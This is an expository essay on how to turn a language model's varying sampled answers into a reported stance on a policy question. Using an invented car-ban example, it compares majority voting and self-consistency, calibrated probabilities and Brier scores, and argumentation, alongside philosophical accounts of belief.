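# Deciding What a Language Model Holds About a Policy: Voting, Probabilities and Argumentation

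## What it means to ask what a model holds about a policy

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. People ask these models about public policy, and researchers do so to find out whether the models lean to one side. But a model can answer yes to a question and then no to the same question a minute later. Anyone who wants to report the model's stance (for, against or undecided) therefore needs an aggregator, a rule that turns a set of answers into one verdict or number.

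One rule for deciding what a model holds about a policy is to take its most frequent answer. Another is to report a calibrated probability, one checked against outcomes so that claims given 70% prove true about 70% of the time. A third, from computational argumentation, is to extract the reasons from the answers, work out which reasons attack which, and accept the ones that survive. These rules can give different results for the same answers, partly because "holds" can mean several things.

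### Why one prompt yields conflicting answers

Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. As Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, explain, a formula then converts the scores into probabilities:

p(token i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i and T is a setting called temperature. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the top-scoring token, and a high one spreads it out. In Hydari and Iqbal's toy example with four candidate tokens, the top-scoring token has a probability of 0.87 at T = 0.5, 0.64 at T = 1 and 0.45 at T = 2, all from the same scores. The software can either always take the top-scoring token (greedy decoding) or draw a token at random according to the probabilities (sampling).

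The chosen token is added to the text, and the model computes the next scores from the longer text, so an early difference can affect every later token. If one answer happens to open with air quality and another with wheelchair users, the two can reach opposite conclusions by steps that each look reasonable.

From here on, a sample is one answer drawn in this way from a fixed prompt, together with any written reasoning. The response distribution is the set of probabilities with which the model gives each possible answer to that prompt at fixed settings. Nobody can list these probabilities for whole texts because there are too many possible texts. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ continuations of only twenty tokens. Researchers can instead draw samples, sort them into a few categories such as yes and no, and estimate the probability of each category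 from the counts. In *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026), for instance, a model that had to name the single best album chose *The Dark Side of the Moon* 90% of the time and one other album 10% of the time. This split shifted somewhat at higher temperatures.

Setting the temperature to 0 often doesn't end the variation, even though the software then always picks the most probable token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a test in which an open model received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and produced 80 different texts. All the responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The company's engineers traced the cause to the server, which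 processes many users' requests in batches. The size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which changes the rounding. After the engineers rewrote the routines to remove this dependence, all 1,000 texts were identical.

That remedy would make a model's answers repeatable without making them more considered. Most people who study the leading commercial models also cannot use it, and some of those models no longer let outsiders choose the temperature at all. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the setting whenever a model reasons before answering, which GPT-6 Astra always does, and Anthropic tells users of Claude Fable 5.2 to leave it out. For these models, the company's own settings determine what counts as "the" response distribution.

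### Ten answers about a car ban

An invented case will serve throughout. A researcher asks a model ten times whether a city should adopt a proposal to ban private cars from its centre, and gets these answers:

| Samples | Answer | Reason | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | No | Disabled residents would lose access | b |
| 3 | Yes | Pollution would fall | a |
| 1 | Yes | The proposal exempts disabled residents | c |

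What does the model hold about the ban? There are at least four things the question could be after.

- The model's most likely answer to this prompt. Six samples out of ten point to no, although ten is a small number and another ten could easily split evenly.
- The whole response distribution. On this reading the model answers no roughly 60% of the time and yes roughly 40%, and nothing further lies behind those figures for anyone to discover.
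- The correct answer. The samples then matter as evidence about the ban itself, much as several people's guesses at the weight of an ox are evidence about the ox.
- A view that withstands objections and rewording. Argument c removes the ground for argument b, because residents with an exemption keep their access. If the six negative answers would turn positive once someone pointed to the exemption, then "no" was more of an oversight than a view.

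Counting the answers gives "no". A probability report gives a number instead of a verdict, with "no" somewhat more likely than "yes". Argumentation gives "yes", because argument c defeats argument b and nothing in the ten samples counters c.

Voting, probabilities and argumentation address different questions. Voting estimates the model's most likely answer, while argumentation aims at a view that survives objection. A probability such as "60% no" is ambiguous. It could describe how often the model will answer no, which we can check by drawing more samples, or how likely it is that no is correct, which we can check only by knowing the truth about the ban.

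### Whether a policy question has a correct answer

That last check may be impossible. Some of the questions the car ban raises are factual. Scientists can measure whether pollution falls, and anyone can read the proposal to see whether the exemption exists. (If it doesn't, argument c fails, however well it answers b.) But suppose we knew all the facts, and the ban would clean the air while making life harder for some residents. We still couldn't measure how much hardship the cleaner air is worth, so two people who agree on every fact can vote differently.

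In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) also note that there is no straightforward way to fact-check a normative claim, a claim about what ought to be so. They put 24 political issues to nine models, and defined a model's stance as its majority answer across three paraphrases of each question. This borrows from two of the meanings above, since it counts answers across different wordings. Even so, the stances stayed stable across their prompting methods in only 118 of 216 combinations of model and issue.

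Some philosophers think that questions of value have true answers. If they are right, a model's answer to such a question can be correct or incorrect, but we still have no list of correct answers to score it against. So an experiment showing that an aggregator finds the right answer more often in arithmetic or medicine is relevant to the factual premises of a policy argument. Applying that result to the conclusion about what should be done requires a further assumption about how to weigh what is at stake.

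### What philosophers require of a belief

Philosophers have long argued about when someone holds a view, mostly in debates about belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes believing something as, roughly, taking it to be the case. A stance on a car ban doesn't fit that description well, because it may be as much a preference as a belief, but two of the main accounts of belief also cover preferences.

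Dispositionalists hold that believing something means being disposed to act as though it were true, for example by agreeing when asked, showing surprise if it turns out false, and relying on it when making plans. They treat what goes on inside the believer as secondary. The encyclopedia gives the example of Rudolfo, an alien who settles in the United States and becomes a tax lawyer and football fan. It seems natural to credit him with beliefs about tax deadlines without knowing what, if anything, is in his head. The standard objection is that behaviour also depends on desires. Someone who expects rain but enjoys getting wet will leave the umbrella at home, and a citizen of Moscow in 1937 who thought Stalin's purges wrong had strong reasons to hide it. A model trained to stay neutral on politics would pose a similar problem. To address this objection, Schwitzgebel (2000), in *A Phenomenal,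 Dispositional Account of Belief*, widens the relevant dispositions to include thoughts and conscious feelings. The part about feelings is hard to apply to a language model because whether models have feelings is an open question.

Of the four meanings, the response distribution fits a dispositionalist view best, because a tendency to answer no 60% of the time is a disposition. But this disposition concerns only one wording of the question, and a dispositionalist would also want to know what the model does when it drafts a memo to the council or ranks the ban against a congestion charge.

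Interpretationists, most famously Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, start from an observer trying to make sense of behaviour. On Dennett's account, a system has a belief if assuming that it has that belief and acts rationally captures a pattern in what it does. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) applies the idea to a character that a language model controlled in a simulated world. The character's starting description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. An observer who doesn't credit the character with that goal can do little to connect its many conversations during the day or explain why a party gradually took shape.

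The model's answers on the car ban could mean that it opposes the ban, or that it favours a ban that protects disabled residents but often overlooks the exemption. Both interpretations fit the ten samples, but only the second gives the researcher reason to expect mostly yes after moving the exemption to the first line of the prompt. An interpretationist will therefore choose the attribution that keeps predicting well in new situations, rather than rely on the count, and so will favour a view that withstands rewording and objections. If two attributions went on predicting equally well, Dennett and Davidson would both accept that there may be no fact about which one is right.

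*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adopts Dennett's approach but warns that changing the context easily changes a model's beliefs, and that models readily take the description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. So if the model's answer in this test flips when the exemption comes first, a researcher cannot tell from this alone whether the prompt brought out a view the model already held or produced a new one.

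What a model holds about a policy may differ from the correct answer, just as people often hold false views. Some philosophers treat truth as a standard for belief, arguing that a belief is correct only if it is true. Others argue that believing something involves the capacity to revise it rationally. This second view lends some support to the argumentation approach, because an opinion that no argument could affect would hardly count as a belief by that standard.

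### Criteria for language models

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, doubt that behaviour alone will reveal stable beliefs in a language model. Economists can find out how confident people are by offering them bets, but a model cannot collect its winnings and may not care about money. Herrmann and Levinstein propose looking inside instead, with probes, which are small separate programs that try to read a belief off the model's internal activity. They set four criteria for what a probe finds, each a matter of degree:

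- Accuracy: it should be mostly right on questions where the model ought to know the answer and the researchers do know it.
- Coherence: it should roughly obey logic and probability, and should not change when a sentence is rephrased without a change of meaning.
- Uniformity: the same method of reading it should work across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers.
- Use: the model should rely on it in producing text, so that altering it alters the output accordingly.

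Accuracy does not directly help with policy questions. Herrmann and Levinstein rule out test sentences such as "Keynesian economics is broadly correct" because experts dispute them. Coherence can still be used, since a researcher can check whether a model contradicts itself without knowing who is right. But coherence alone is a weak test. A probe that tracked what most Westerners believe could pass it just as well as one that tracked what the model takes to be true, and on a political question a researcher could easily confuse the two and find the mistake hard to notice. Probes have failed even on simpler material. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences to a set of common facts, the accuracy of one earlier method fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%.

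Together, the criteria favour a view that stays the same when the question is reworded, with correctness as a check on easy questions. They do not test whether the view would withstand a counterargument.

Their doubts about behaviour look less secure than they did in 2024. Those doubts rested partly on the fact that models did little except output text and did not plan over long periods. OpenAI now describes GPT-6 Astra as carrying out multi-step work across browsers and professional software, so there is more behaviour to interpret. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, also tested directly whether models' behaviour is consistent. They took 500 cases in each of three areas (screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the werewolf in a party game, and forecasting social science experiments) and gave each model 16 prompts about each case. Some prompts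 asked for a probability, some for a decision and some for a bet at stated odds. They used some of the answers to infer a single number for each case, the model's supposed degree of belief, and then predicted the other answers from it. For the most capable models the predictions ranked cases well, scoring 0.8 to 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The predictions were much worse for weaker models.

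This is good evidence that the best models have something like stable beliefs about matters of fact. It is not yet evidence about policy views, because all three areas concern a yes-or-no state of the world. But the method infers the hidden number from the model's answers without needing the truth, so a researcher could in principle ask a model 16 differently framed questions about the car ban and see whether one number predicts the replies. The model's reasoning would complicate this test. When Smolin and Wilder let a model begin reasoning and then questioned several continuations of the same reasoning, they found that its beliefs shifted appreciably along the way. Each of the ten car-ban samples contains its own reasoning, so each may end with its own belief, and it may be wrong to attribute any of these beliefs to the model as a whole.

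## The case for counting answers: majority voting and self-consistency

Counting the answers and reporting the most frequent one takes no training, no second model and no calculation beyond a tally, although each further sample takes as much computation as the first. The method is transparent, since anyone who has the ten answers about the car ban can redo the count, and it treats all samples alike. It also needs no judge, which probably matters most for policy questions. A person or model weighing the arguments must decide whether an exemption for disabled residents answers the worry about access, and may have opinions about cars. Counting requires such decisions only in wording the prompt and sorting unclear answers.

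Researchers have also had trouble beating the plain count with more elaborate rules. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested seven ways of weighting answers by signs of confidence, on eight open models and five sets of test questions. After correction for the number of comparisons, none of the 280 combinations beat unweighted voting. The weighted and unweighted votes picked the same answer 98.5% of the time, and when they differed, the weighted vote was right only 56.3% of the time.

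### Self-consistency

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced the standard version for language models. The model writes out its reasoning before each answer. The researcher draws m samples, keeps only the final answers a₁, …, aₘ, and returns

arg maxₐ Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a)

Here 1(aᵢ = a) is 1 if sample i gave answer a and 0 otherwise, so the sum counts the votes for a. The "arg max" picks the answer with the most votes. If there are more than two possible answers, the winner may have less than half the votes.

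Why throw the reasoning away after asking for it? Wang and colleagues treat it as a route to the answer. Many routes r can lead to the same answer, and the answer's total probability is the sum over all of them:

P(a | prompt) = Σᵣ P(r, a | prompt)

The vote estimates this sum without listing every chain of reasoning, so it can give a different answer from greedy decoding, which follows only one chain. Suppose the likeliest single chain has a probability of 5% and ends in yes, while thousands of less likely chains ending in no add up to 60%. Greedy decoding may well return yes, but a large vote will almost certainly return no.

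Wang and colleagues expected voting to improve accuracy because correct reasoning, however varied, tends to reach the same answer, while mistakes lead to different ones. In 2022, voting over 40 samples per question raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model on school mathematics problems from 56.5% to 74.4%. But a yes-or-no policy question has only one wrong answer, so mistaken samples all agree with each other. If six chains of reasoning all overlook the exemption, the vote will be a unanimous no.

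The gains from voting have since shrunk. Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on a mathematics test from 98% to 99.6% by using 15 samples, at about 15 times the cost. A second model picked the most consistent answer, so this was not strictly a vote count. Much of the decline may be because few errors are left to remove. On the same test, Althoubi found that using eight samples instead of one added 1.1 percentage points for models that reason at length and 3.5 for models that don't, but voting removed about a quarter of the errors in both groups.

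Althoubi also ran two Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on and off. Reasoning made the models right more often, but in all ten comparisons it also made two wrong answers to the same problem more likely to match. For the smaller model on the mathematics test, the chance of a match rose from 38% to 51%. So the assumption that wrong answers will usually differ looks weaker for models that reason, as the leading ones now do.

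### What May and Condorcet proved

In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that simple majority is the only voting rule for two options that meets four conditions. The rule must give a result, possibly a tie, for every pattern of votes. It must treat all voters alike and both options alike. Finally, if yes is tied or ahead and one voter moves towards yes, then yes must win.

These conditions suit samples well. There is no reason to give the third sample more weight than the eighth, and requiring a two-thirds majority for yes would bias the measurement toward the status quo. A researcher who accepts the conditions and looks only at the yes-or-no answers therefore has to use majority rule. But the theorem covers only rules that take votes as their input, so it is no argument against a method that also uses the reasons. It also allows for abstentions but not for a third option, so it no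 longer applies if a researcher treats "undecided" as a verdict of its own.

May's theorem does not mention truth. The jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785 does. Suppose that one of two answers is correct and that each of n voters, with n odd, independently picks it with probability p. The probability that the majority is correct is then

Σₖ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2

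where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of n. With 11 samples and p = 0.6 this comes to about 0.75, so the vote is more reliable than a single sample. With p = 0.4 it comes to about 0.25, and the vote is less reliable. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) gives the change in this probability when the number of voters grows from 2m + 1 to 2m + 3:

C(2m + 1, m) pᵐ⁺¹ (1 − p)ᵐ⁺¹ (2p − 1)

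Only the last factor can be negative, and it is negative exactly when p is below one half, so each extra pair of votes helps when p is above one half and hurts when it is below.

Samples from a fixed prompt meet the independence condition better than most juries do, because the software draws each one without access to the others. But p varies from question to question. A model that is right 60% of the time overall may be right 90% of the time on half the yes-or-no questions and 30% of the time on the other half. One sample per question scores 60%. A majority vote over very many samples gets the first half right and the second half wrong, so it scores 50%. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (2026) analyses such mixtures, including some in which accuracy rises and falls repeatedly as votes are added.

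Condorcet's theorem could apply to the question of whether the car ban would reduce pollution. It could apply to whether cleaner air is worth the hardship only if that question has a correct answer, and even then nobody could check whether p, the probability that a single vote is correct, is above one half.

### Convergence on the most likely answer

*Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that, as samples accumulate, the share giving each answer approaches the model's probability of giving that answer. With enough samples, voting therefore picks the model's most likely answer without needing an answer key, whether or not that answer is true. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) calls voting a "mode amplifier", where the mode is the most likely answer. On 6.6% of the problems in its experiments, the model gave the correct answer at least once but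 gave a particular wrong answer more often.

That is a defect in a method for finding the truth. But a method for finding the model's most likely answer to a prompt should do this, and it works for policy questions as well as for arithmetic.

How many samples does it take? Cordero-Encinar and Duncan (2025), in *Certified Self-Consistency*, assume independent samples and a single most likely answer. With k possible answers and a gap of δ between the probabilities of the top two, the chance that a vote of n samples misses the most likely answer is at most

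(k − 1) exp(−nδ² / 2)

Suppose the model's real probabilities on the car ban are 60% no and 40% yes, so δ = 0.2. Getting the bound down to 5% takes 150 samples. With only ten samples, the exact chance that yes wins is 17%, and the chance of a tie is 20%. If the model answered no 90% of the time, ten samples would bring the bound below 5%.

In practice the researcher doesn't know δ, so Cordero-Encinar and Duncan propose a stopping rule, the Martingale Majority Certificate, that uses the votes as they arrive. It keeps two running scores, one comparing the leading answer with the runner-up and one comparing it with all the remaining answers together. Each score starts at 1, rises with a vote for the leader and falls with a vote for the answer or answers it compares the leader with. If the leader isn't really ahead, the chance that both scores ever reach 1/ε is at most ε. Sampling stops once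 both have reached 1/ε, which is 20 for a 5% error rate. Because the guarantee covers the whole run, the researcher can check after every sample without raising the error rate, whereas repeated checks with an ordinary significance test would raise it.

With one of the recommended settings, and assuming that no leads throughout, the score against the runner-up after six votes for no and four for yes is about 0.64. Ten samples thus provide no real evidence that "no" is the model's most likely answer. The expected cost is roughly

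2(p₁ + p₂) ln(1/ε) / (p₁ − p₂)²

samples, where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the top two answers. For a 60–40 split and a 5% error rate this is again about 150.

*CITE* (2026) points out that the certificate is stricter than it needs to be, since an answer can be the most likely one without being more likely than all the others combined. In several of its tests, the top answer had only 20–30% of the probability and thousands of others shared the rest. The rule in *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) needs many more samples. At a 5% error rate, it cannot stop before the 53rd sample even if all the samples agree. It is also unclear what such certificates certify when samples are correlated, as *Realized versus Population Reliability* (2026) discusses. A researcher would have this problem if they asked the ten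 questions in one long conversation, where earlier answers can influence later ones.

### When the most likely answer is wrong

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) measures how often voting lowers accuracy on hard questions. It uses GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Bahuguna drew 64 samples per question from two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, and compared the accuracy of the 64-sample vote with the average accuracy of a single sample.

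| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on which voting lowered accuracy | 56.6% | 65.7% |
| Average accuracy, one sample | 34.2% | 27.3% |
| Average accuracy, vote of 64 | 36.9% | 31.3% |

Voting can hurt on most questions and still raise the average because the largest possible gain on a question is bigger than the largest possible loss. If the correct answer is not the most likely one, its probability is at most one half, so voting can lower accuracy on that question by at most 50 points. If it is the most likely one, its probability may be only a little over a quarter, and voting can then add nearly 75 points. The results fit this pattern, with worst losses of 47 and 46 points and gains of as much as 66 or 70 on a few questions. Llama's results are weaker evidence than Qwen's because random guessing would already score 25%.

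Agreement among the samples was not a reliable guide to which questions to vote on. Bahuguna tested a rule that draws eight samples, accepts their most common answer if at least 75% agree, and otherwise holds the full vote of 64. It saved about a third of the samples but left accuracy almost unchanged. When at least 75% of all the samples agreed, the winning answer was right 52.5% of the time for Qwen and only 28.6% for Llama, which did slightly better (30.4%) when agreement was below 50%. Bahuguna has no explanation for this failure. Measures based on token probabilities did not solve the problem either.

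These are weak models answering hard questions. Larger models make fewer mistakes but still repeat the ones they make. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed runs by 53 participants in a graduate course, who drew 50 samples per question. On GPQA, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples gave the same answer in 77% of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent and about as accurate. An exploratory check on three Claude models, up to Opus 4.7, found similar overconfidence.

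Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on financial questions, which the two models answered correctly about 91% of the time. Sixty percent of the wrong answers had a consistency score of at least 0.8 out of 1. Consistency still helped predict correctness, since by their counts about 6% of the consistent answers were wrong, compared with 34% of the inconsistent ones. But in most of the experiment they altered the questions, for example by paraphrasing them or reordering the options, so it is only indirect evidence about repeated sampling from one prompt.

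One paper, *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026), reports that voting harmed a recent model. Under self-consistency, Claude Opus 4.5 lost 3.7% in accuracy and got wrong 23% of the easy problems it had solved with a single sample. The proposed explanation is that the model second-guesses itself when it has to produce several lines of reasoning. This could not happen with separately drawn samples, because none of them has access to the others, so the result is weak evidence against ordinary voting.

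Agreement among samples seems to be a useful sign of correctness where a model is usually right, but a poor one on questions that are hard for it. All these experiments needed an answer key to measure correctness. If all ten samples had opposed the car ban, that would be good evidence of what the model tends to answer, but the experiments would give no reason to think the ban is a bad idea.

### Variants that repair particular defects

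A sample that names only one answer doesn't show whether another came a close second. In *Ranked Voting based Self-Consistency of Large Language Models*, Wang, Wang and Huang (2025) have each sample rank the possible answers. They combine the rankings by instant runoff (repeatedly eliminating the answer with the fewest first places and transferring its votes until one has a majority), by Borda count (points for each position) or by mean reciprocal rank (1 for first place, ½ for second, ⅓ for third). With a small Llama model, average accuracy on six tests was 62.5% with ordinary voting and 65.8% with the best of the three methods.

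The choice of voting rule can change which answer wins. In one of their examples, three samples rank X above Y above Z, two rank Y above Z above X, and three rank Z above X above Y. Instant runoff eliminates Y and elects Z by five votes to three. A Borda count of the same rankings gives X 17 points, Z 16 and Y 15, so X wins. Rankings could be useful for comparing a car ban with a congestion charge and with no change, but they add nothing when the question is a plain yes or no.

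Counting also requires answers that can be matched with each other, but a model may reply to the car-ban question with a page of text that ends up favouring a ban at weekends. *The Majority is not always right* (Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes universal self-consistency, which handles free text by giving all the samples back to the model and asking it to choose the most coherent one. The result then depends on the model's judgement of the samples, which counting avoids.

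An equal vote leaves some of the information in the samples unused. Sakai, Song and Larson (2026), in *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, split 128 samples into 16 groups of eight. A group whose members agree keeps most of its vote for its own answer, while a divided group passes most of its vote to groups with similar reasoning. On 12,032 exam-style questions, this raised a small model's accuracy from 40.7% to 42.2%, and the whole gain came from letting divided groups keep less of their vote. Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Consistency for Accurate and Coherent LLM Answer Aggregation*, favour answers whose samples produced similar activity inside the model, with gains of up to 4%. Their method requires access to the model's internals, which outsiders don't have for the leading commercial models.

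One variant is designed to recover correct answers that lost the vote. Zhao and colleagues trained a small model to read eight solutions to a mathematics problem, correct or combine them, and write a final answer. On one set of competition problems, single samples scored 35.7%, majority voting 45.9% and the trained model 50.0%. Without the training, the same model scored 44.9%, slightly below majority voting. Because the training rewarded correct answers, nobody could repeat it for questions about what a city ought to do.

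*When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) distinguishes overrides that correct a wrong majority answer from those that replace a right one with a wrong one. Accepting argument c and reporting "yes" on the car ban would also override the majority, but without an answer key nobody could show whether that corrected an error.

### The vote on the car ban

The samples are six to four for "no" on the ban, but the majority verdict omits that margin and would be the same at ten to zero. It also omits the reasons, so the one sample that mentions the exemption counts no more than any of the six that leave it out. Drawing more samples would not help, because if the model overlooks the exemption and answers "no" 60% of the time, "no" is more likely to win with a thousand samples than with ten. Majority voting also doesn't check whether the verdict fits the majority answers to related questions.

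Someone who favours voting can reply that the oversight is part of how the model behaves. Most people who ask it about the ban will get "no", and a researcher who corrects the oversight is describing a better-informed model than the one people use. That is a good defence if the aim is to report what users will see, but a one-word verdict is then incomplete, because on the same estimate about 40% of them will see "yes".

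## The case for reporting a calibrated probability

Reporting "yes, 0.40" for the car ban keeps the margin that a majority verdict omits. Readers who want a verdict can still get one by checking whether the probability is above one half.

A calibrated probability matters most when the two possible mistakes have unequal costs. Suppose a council officer asks a model whether the ban would cut off some disabled residents, to decide whether to pay for a survey. The survey costs 1 unit, and missing a real problem costs 9. If the probability of a problem is p, skipping the survey has an expected cost of 9p, so the survey is worth paying for whenever p is above 1/9. The officer should pay at p = 0.40 and not at p = 0.05, yet a majority verdict would probably be "no" in both cases. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) describes automated systems that already use such rules to decide when to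 pass a case to a human.

Rare answers can matter too. A council that puts a model on its website may want to know if the model endorses the ban in 4% of its replies. But that figure is a frequency, and the officer needs the probability that a claim about the city is true. People call both numbers the model's "probability", and it is easy to measure one and report it as the other.

### Four numbers that people confuse

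- Sample frequency is the share of samples that give an answer, which is 0.40 for yes on the car ban.
- Token probability is the probability the model gives to the word "yes" at the point where it answers. Reading it requires access to the model's scores, which many companies don't provide.
- Stated confidence is the figure the model writes when someone asks how sure it is.
- Recalibrated confidence is any of these after a correction. If claims that a model puts at 90% turn out true 70% of the time, the simplest correction replaces 90 with 70. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) mentions temperature scaling, which divides the model's scores by a constant chosen to fit a set of questions with known answers.

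A model's token probabilities can differ greatly from the probabilities it states. Li and colleagues asked Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, whether a label applied to a text and, separately, whether it did not apply. The two probabilities for "yes" should sum to 1. On average, they summed to 0.74 for token probabilities and 1.05 for stated ones. In 196 of 480 pairs, "no" had the higher token probability for both questions.

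Token probability and sample frequency differ even more when the model reasons before answering. Bahuguna measured the answer-token margin of Qwen2.5-7B on the graduate-level science questions used in the voting experiments. This margin is the natural logarithm of the chosen option letter's probability minus that of the next most likely letter's probability. Samples that disagreed with the most common answer to their question still had a median margin of at least 20.4, at which the chosen letter is more than 700 million times as likely as the next. Bahuguna infers that the reasoning has settled the answer by the time the model writes it, and that samples differ because their reasoning differs. So the answer token in each of the ten car-ban samples could have a probability close to 1, even though the samples split six to four.

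The margin carries a little information about which questions the model gets right, but Bahuguna found no sign that it helps in choosing between conflicting answers to the same question. A researcher with ten conflicting samples about one car ban has to make that choice. Across all the questions, 82.0% of correct samples had a margin above 10, compared with 76.2% of wrong ones. That gap of about 6 points is small but probably real (the 95% interval runs from 1.6 to 9.9). When Bahuguna compared right and wrong samples of the same question, the gap was −1.4 points, with an interval from −5.0 to 2.1. This evidence comes from one small model, and nobody could run the comparison on policy questions, because it requires sorting the samples into right and wrong.

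### How far 0.40 can be trusted as a frequency

Four yes answers in ten give an estimate of 0.40, but ten samples leave a lot of room for chance. The Wilson interval, a standard method that works tolerably well for small samples, gives the range

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p̂ is the observed share, n the number of samples and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. For the car ban it runs from about 0.17 to 0.69. With 40 yes answers in 100 samples, it would run from about 0.31 to 0.50.

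More samples shrink the interval around the frequency at one temperature, but the frequency itself changes with the temperature. If the whole answer is a single token, the calculation is simple. As *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) sets out, temperature T raises each next-token probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the model says no with probability 0.60 at T = 1. At T = 0.5 this becomes

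0.60² / (0.60² + 0.40²) ≈ 0.69

and at T = 2 it becomes about 0.55. "No" stays ahead at every temperature, because raising two positive numbers to the same positive power never changes which is larger. That is a point in favour of voting, since the verdict here is stable and the probability isn't.

This stability can disappear once the model reasons before answering. Suppose that at T = 1 the model starts its reasoning with pollution 60% of the time and with disabled access 40% of the time. After starting with access, it always answers no. After starting with pollution, it answers yes two-thirds of the time, so it answers yes 40% of the time overall. At T = 0.5, the chance of starting with pollution rises to 69% and the chance of yes after it rises to 80%, so the model answers yes 55% of the time. The most likely answer has changed from no to yes, even though the more likely option at each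 step is the same.

This happens because temperature is applied to one token at a time, without accounting for what can follow each token. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, prove that lowering the temperature is not the same as favouring the most likely complete texts. In the example, squaring the probabilities of the complete answers and rescaling would give yes only 44%. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) gives a similar example, where answers that begin with a particular token get a probability of 0.308 at a temperature of ½, but 0.213 when the probabilities of complete answers are squared and rescaled. A reported frequency is therefore hard to interpret unless the temperature is reported too.

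### Calibration error and the Brier score

Calibration compares probabilities with outcomes. To measure it, researchers usually sort claims into bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of claims that proved true. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the size of the bins:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) |average confidence in bin b − share true in bin b|

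If a model assigns 90% to ten claims, of which seven are true, and 60% to another ten, of which six are true, the gaps are 0.2 and 0, and the error is their average, 0.1.

A model's probabilities can have a low calibration error and still not help anyone tell which answers to trust. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) point out in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* that a model has a calibration error of zero if it is right 60% of the time and states 60% for every answer.

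The Brier score penalises this. It is the average squared distance between the stated probability pᵢ and the outcome yᵢ, which is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one:

(1/n) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower scores are better. The model that always states 60% scores 0.24, while a model that gives 1 to every true claim and 0 to every false claim scores 0.

The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting honestly. Suppose a forecaster believes a claim with probability q and reports p. The expected score is

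q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The report affects only the first term, which is smallest when p = q. Someone who is 70% sure expects a penalty of 0.21 for saying 70% and 0.30 for saying 100%. The squaring is essential because, if the rule used plain distance, the same person would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying 70% and 0.30 for saying 100%, and would do better by exaggerating.

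### How well calibrated current models are

On questions with known answers, the best models can state their confidence about as well as a person. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 commercial models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions and asked for a probability with each answer. Some questions were deliberately almost unanswerable, such as one about the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best (lowest) Brier scores, both 0.103. A person with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Guessing at random and always stating 25% would score 0.1875. Five of the models did worse than that, including a recent one, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which scored 0.367.

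Smaller models are much worse at stating their confidence. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. A model's internal activity may still contain information about whether its answer is right. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that this activity tracks accuracy, but along a direction almost unrelated to the one that tracks stated confidence.

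Sample frequency did better than stated confidence when Matta and colleagues tested an open Qwen reasoning model on 1,500 hard factual questions. They drew 16 samples per question and used the share that agreed with an answer as the confidence in it. The calibration error, in a variant that squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy, was 0.25 for sample frequency and 0.78 for stated confidence. Sample frequency also separated right from wrong answers better (0.83 against 0.56, where 0.5 is chance). But an error of 0.25 is still large. Treating an agreement rate as the model's degree of belief also assumes that the model gives each answer at a rate equal to the probability it assigns to that answer being correct. Matta and colleagues call this assumption sampling faithfulness. A model that always gave its best guess, even when unsure, would violate it.

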